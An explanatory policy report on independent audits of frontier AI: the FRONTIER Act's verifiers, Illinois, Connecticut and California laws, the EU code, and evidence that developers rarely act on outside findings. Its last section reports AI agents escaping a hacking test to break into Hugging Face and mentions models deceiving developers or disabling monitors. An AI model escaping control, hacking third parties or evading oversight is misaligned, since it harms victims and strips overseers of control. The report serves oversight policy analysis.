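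A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and simultaneously report to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to make such value judgements, but the bill leaves much of this one to the IVO, using methods the Under Secretary has approved.

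Licence applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. That could be difficult for a firm whose income comes from a few AI companies, and the bill leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. An IVO would lose its licence if it abandoned its approved plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule resembles the incentives Bova et al. recommend, because it penalises missed faults without requiring the IVO to find any.

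An IVO would face little penalty for carelessness beyond losing its licence. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take on the work without some protection, because one mistake could bankrupt them, but the bill's protection is so broad that the threat of a lawsuit would do little to discourage carelessness.

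Much would therefore depend on the Under Secretary, who could order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings, as the researchers did in Gujarat. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position in one line of its definitions, with no budget and no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft had given similar duties to the government's existing AI testing body and authorised $100 million a year for it. The new office would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An underfunded regulator might license weak verifiers and rarely check them, which would make the system look stricter than it was.

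King supports the bill but finds gaps in its coverage. A company that spent more than $10 billion before earning any revenue would escape the IVO requirement. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it, even if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

### State laws

Illinois has the only American law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must retain an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first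 violation and $3 million for later ones.

The law lets the developer choose its auditor and gives the state no easy way to check the audit. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found no provision explicitly giving any state body the right to see the unredacted report. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

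The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations of this kind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the provision's targets. If Congress passed the bill but did not fund the new office, the Act could displace a modest state requirement without a working federal replacement.

Connecticut has chosen a voluntary pilot. It will run from July 2027 to June 2030, and the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). A later bill, listed as Public Act 26-100 in UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026), replaced these provisions with ones the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) calls substantially similar. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check and what level of risk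 is acceptable. The department can withdraw its approval if the verification proves ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes harm because of a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

A developer that passes can use that result as evidence if someone sues it over an injury or property damage of the kind the IVO checked for. It can't do so if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction that the IVO required. It also can't use the result in a case that the attorney general or a state agency brings.

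California's SB 813 would have given developers a shield against liability for harm if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session. The shield would have attracted more developers than Connecticut's limited evidence rule, but it would also have made a lenient verifier more valuable to them. AI Frontiers predicts that similar bills will return, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model.

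### The European Union

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. The companies choose the evaluators themselves, subject to requirements on expertise and security. The code has no licensing system for evaluators.

The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through the full risk assessment. The second is when the company fails to find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

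Both exceptions are sensible, since a minor update may not need a new audit and there are few qualified evaluators. But the company is the first to judge whether its model is similar enough, and it could make evaluators hard to find by offering low fees or poor access. The Commission would have to look at how a company searched before accepting that nobody suitable was available.

The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding requirements in the EU's AI Act. The act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and a company that rejects the code must show that it complies in some other way. These duties began on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until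 August 2, 2027 to comply.

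## What companies do with audit findings

Good rules on payment and licensing can make an auditor more willing to report a fault, but the company still has to fix it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues searched the public record for signs that companies had acted on outside findings, but found few.

### What happened to 1,120 findings

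The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings, then kept 211 that reported a bad test result, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard. They used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so companies can't easily object that the standard was somebody else's. Of these 211, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

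For each of the 179, they looked for a specific response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The response had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and credit the finding. For example, if an evaluator showed that a chatbot would help plan a cyberattack, a company that announced a new filter and named the evaluator's report as the reason would count as having responded, but a company that said only that it is always improving its safeguards would not.

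Of the 179 findings, 154 (86%) had no such response. The researchers documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding action in only one case. A company that ignored a finding therefore had little reason to expect a government to act on it.

Companies may have fixed some of the 154 findings (86%) that have no fix on public record. A company may fix a fault quietly because an announcement would attract hackers or lawsuits, or it may credit its own staff, who may have found the fault first. If companies fixed half of the 154, the true total would be 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, rather than the 25 (14%) on record. The true total could also be lower than 25, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

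Timing and selection could also affect the result. Companies had only about three months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out. And when an evaluator finds a fault before release, the company may fix it without either of them publishing anything, so the study could miss some of the most successful audits. The Belfer Center researchers therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. That is still a serious criticism, because customers and regulators can't rely on fixes they can't see.

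### Face recognition companies that improved

The clearest record of companies improving after an audit is from 2018. *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit.

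| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit did much better in the second than Amazon and Kairos, which the first hadn't tested. This suggests that public embarrassment helped, though without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, nobody knows how fast they had been improving. The second audit also reused the first one's photographs, so a company could have tuned its software to those photographs.

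Conditions for getting a fix were unusually favourable. The audit produced one number per company that journalists could compare, and fixing the fault improved the product for paying customers. A company has less commercial reason to repair a weakness in how it monitors its own AI agents, because customers never see it. Publicity doesn't always lead companies to fix even faults that are easy to explain, as the repeated audits of Facebook's advertising showed.

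### From a finding to a fix

Raji and colleagues list "post-audit actions", meaning requirements to act on the results, among the five main features of any audit system. In industries with established oversight, a company usually receives formal notice of a finding and a deadline to answer or act. It then carries out a remedy, and an inspector or auditor tests whether the remedy worked. The public can usually see at least part of the record, and a company that does nothing usually faces a penalty.

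| Step | Aircraft | Medicines | Company accounts | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The regulator issues a directive to owners | Inspectors give the manufacturer a written list of faults | The auditor tells managers and directors | Evaluators often share a draft, by agreement |
| Deadline | Set in each directive | Normally 15 working days to answer | The next annual report, or sooner for some illegal acts | None for most findings |
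| Remedy | Set in the directive | The manufacturer proposes one and the regulator judges it | The company corrects its accounts or controls | The company decides whether to act |
| Re-test | Inspections and maintenance records | Follow-up inspection | Next year's audit | Only if an evaluator returns |
| Public record | Directives | Warning letters, and letters closing the case | Audited accounts and serious weaknesses in controls | Evaluators' reports, with few replies |
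| Penalty | Fines, or a ban on flying the aircraft | Seizure of products, or a court order | Fines, or removal from the stock exchange | Rarely any for ignoring a finding |

The table shows US practice in simplified form. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. But an outside evaluator's finding doesn't oblige the Commission to use these powers.

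The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation crashes and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. When it sends a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, however, the law requires a written reply within 90 days that accepts it or gives reasons for refusing. The board publishes the replies and states whether it finds them acceptable. A legislature could require AI companies to answer serious outside findings in the same way. Companies could still reject mistaken findings, and researchers would no longer have to search announcements for signs of a response.

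If a US financial auditor reports a serious illegal act to a listed company's board because managers have failed to correct it, the board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must. An AI evaluator whose client fails to correct a serious problem usually has no recourse beyond publishing what its contract allows.

Under the law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the board keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. This arrangement could suit AI well, because it gives a company a reason to act and keeps attackers from learning about a weakness in the meantime. The period would have to be much shorter, since a company may replace a model several times in a year.

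Someone inside the company must also have the authority to act on a finding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observes that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. For example, an evaluator might report that a model helps novices with dangerous biology 12% of the time. If the framework sets no limit and doesn't name who can delay a launch, the launch will probably go ahead while staff discuss the result.

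Developers of AI agents publish little about third-party testing or security problems. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, of which 23 came with no data from third-party testing. Developers had published known security incidents or concerns for only five. Users of the other 25 can't tell whether any problems went unreported.

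### Testing whether the fix worked

An auditor who returns after a fix shouldn't retest only the questions that the chatbot failed. Suppose a chatbot gets each of 60 hard questions wrong half the time. The auditor asks each question once and records about 30 failures. If the auditor later repeats only those 30, the chatbot will get about 15 right, and the company can claim to have halved its errors without changing anything. The company could also have trained the chatbot on those 30 questions.

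A fresh sample avoids both problems. If the chatbot failed 10% of 300 questions before the fix and 3% of 300 new questions of the same kind after it, the improvement is 7 ± 4 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should also check that the fix hasn't caused new faults, such as refusing to answer any question about voting.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the research organisation FAR.AI argues that companies should publish safety results from both before and after they add safeguards. Two models might each give dangerous answers 1% of the time with safeguards, but 2% and 40% of the time without them. If companies published only the results with safeguards, the models would look equally safe, but someone who got past the second model's safeguards would have a far more dangerous tool. Google's report on Gemini 1.5, an older model, covered only the results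 with safeguards in place.

### California's missing incident report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, made some of these steps mandatory for frontier developers when it took effect in January 2026. It was the first US law of its kind. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Outside auditors can file reports too, because the office must also accept them from the public.

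California said that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold of its AI safety law, SB 53, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The break-in had looked like the kind of event the law was meant to cover. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The public learned about OpenAI's part in the break-in because the company chose to disclose it.

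The problem lies in the definition. An event counts as a critical safety incident in four cases:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

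A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in was far too small to qualify, and because it injured nobody, it also doesn't fit the two cases that require injury.

The law's provision on deception is harder to dismiss. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring that behaviour out, and Goyal and colleagues mention this exclusion in explaining why the law did not apply. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. A lawyer could argue that the test was designed to make them hack a practice target, not to make them escape and deceive their developer. The office of State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable. A company with 15 days to decide is likely to choose the reading that doesn't require a report.

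Companies in some other industries must report near misses. A US airline must immediately notify investigators when an aircraft's flight controls fail, even if the aircraft lands safely. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, took a similar approach. It would have given developers 72 hours to report events that raised the risk of catastrophe, including a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A legislative committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California State Assembly.

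*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. It urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A law that requires reports only after injuries will produce little evidence about the failures that precede them.

Even a reportable incident would go through only some of the six steps. According to Counsel Stack, which reproduces the law, the report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to say how it will prevent a repeat, and nobody has to test the fix. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the state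 must start publishing annual summaries by January 2027, but these will be anonymised, so readers won't be able to check whether a particular company solved its problem.

SB 53 has a stronger mechanism for enforcing promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outsider's finding like this can lead to a penalty if the state agrees with it. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can make violations less likely by keeping their promises vague.

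The attorney general also has powers that don't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, and subpoenaed OpenAI over its models' behaviour, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Investigators can use those powers only once they know that something has happened, and incident reports are meant to provide that information.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face break-in. But the definition, as Constantin quotes it, refers only to harm to third parties, so it would leave out a model that disabled its own developer's monitors or tampered with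 its successor's training.

Bauer-Kahan introduced a broader bill in December. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would lower the catastrophe threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, and let a state agency shut down a model in an emergency. The disclosure requirement would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but the lower threshold alone would not have, because nobody was hurt.
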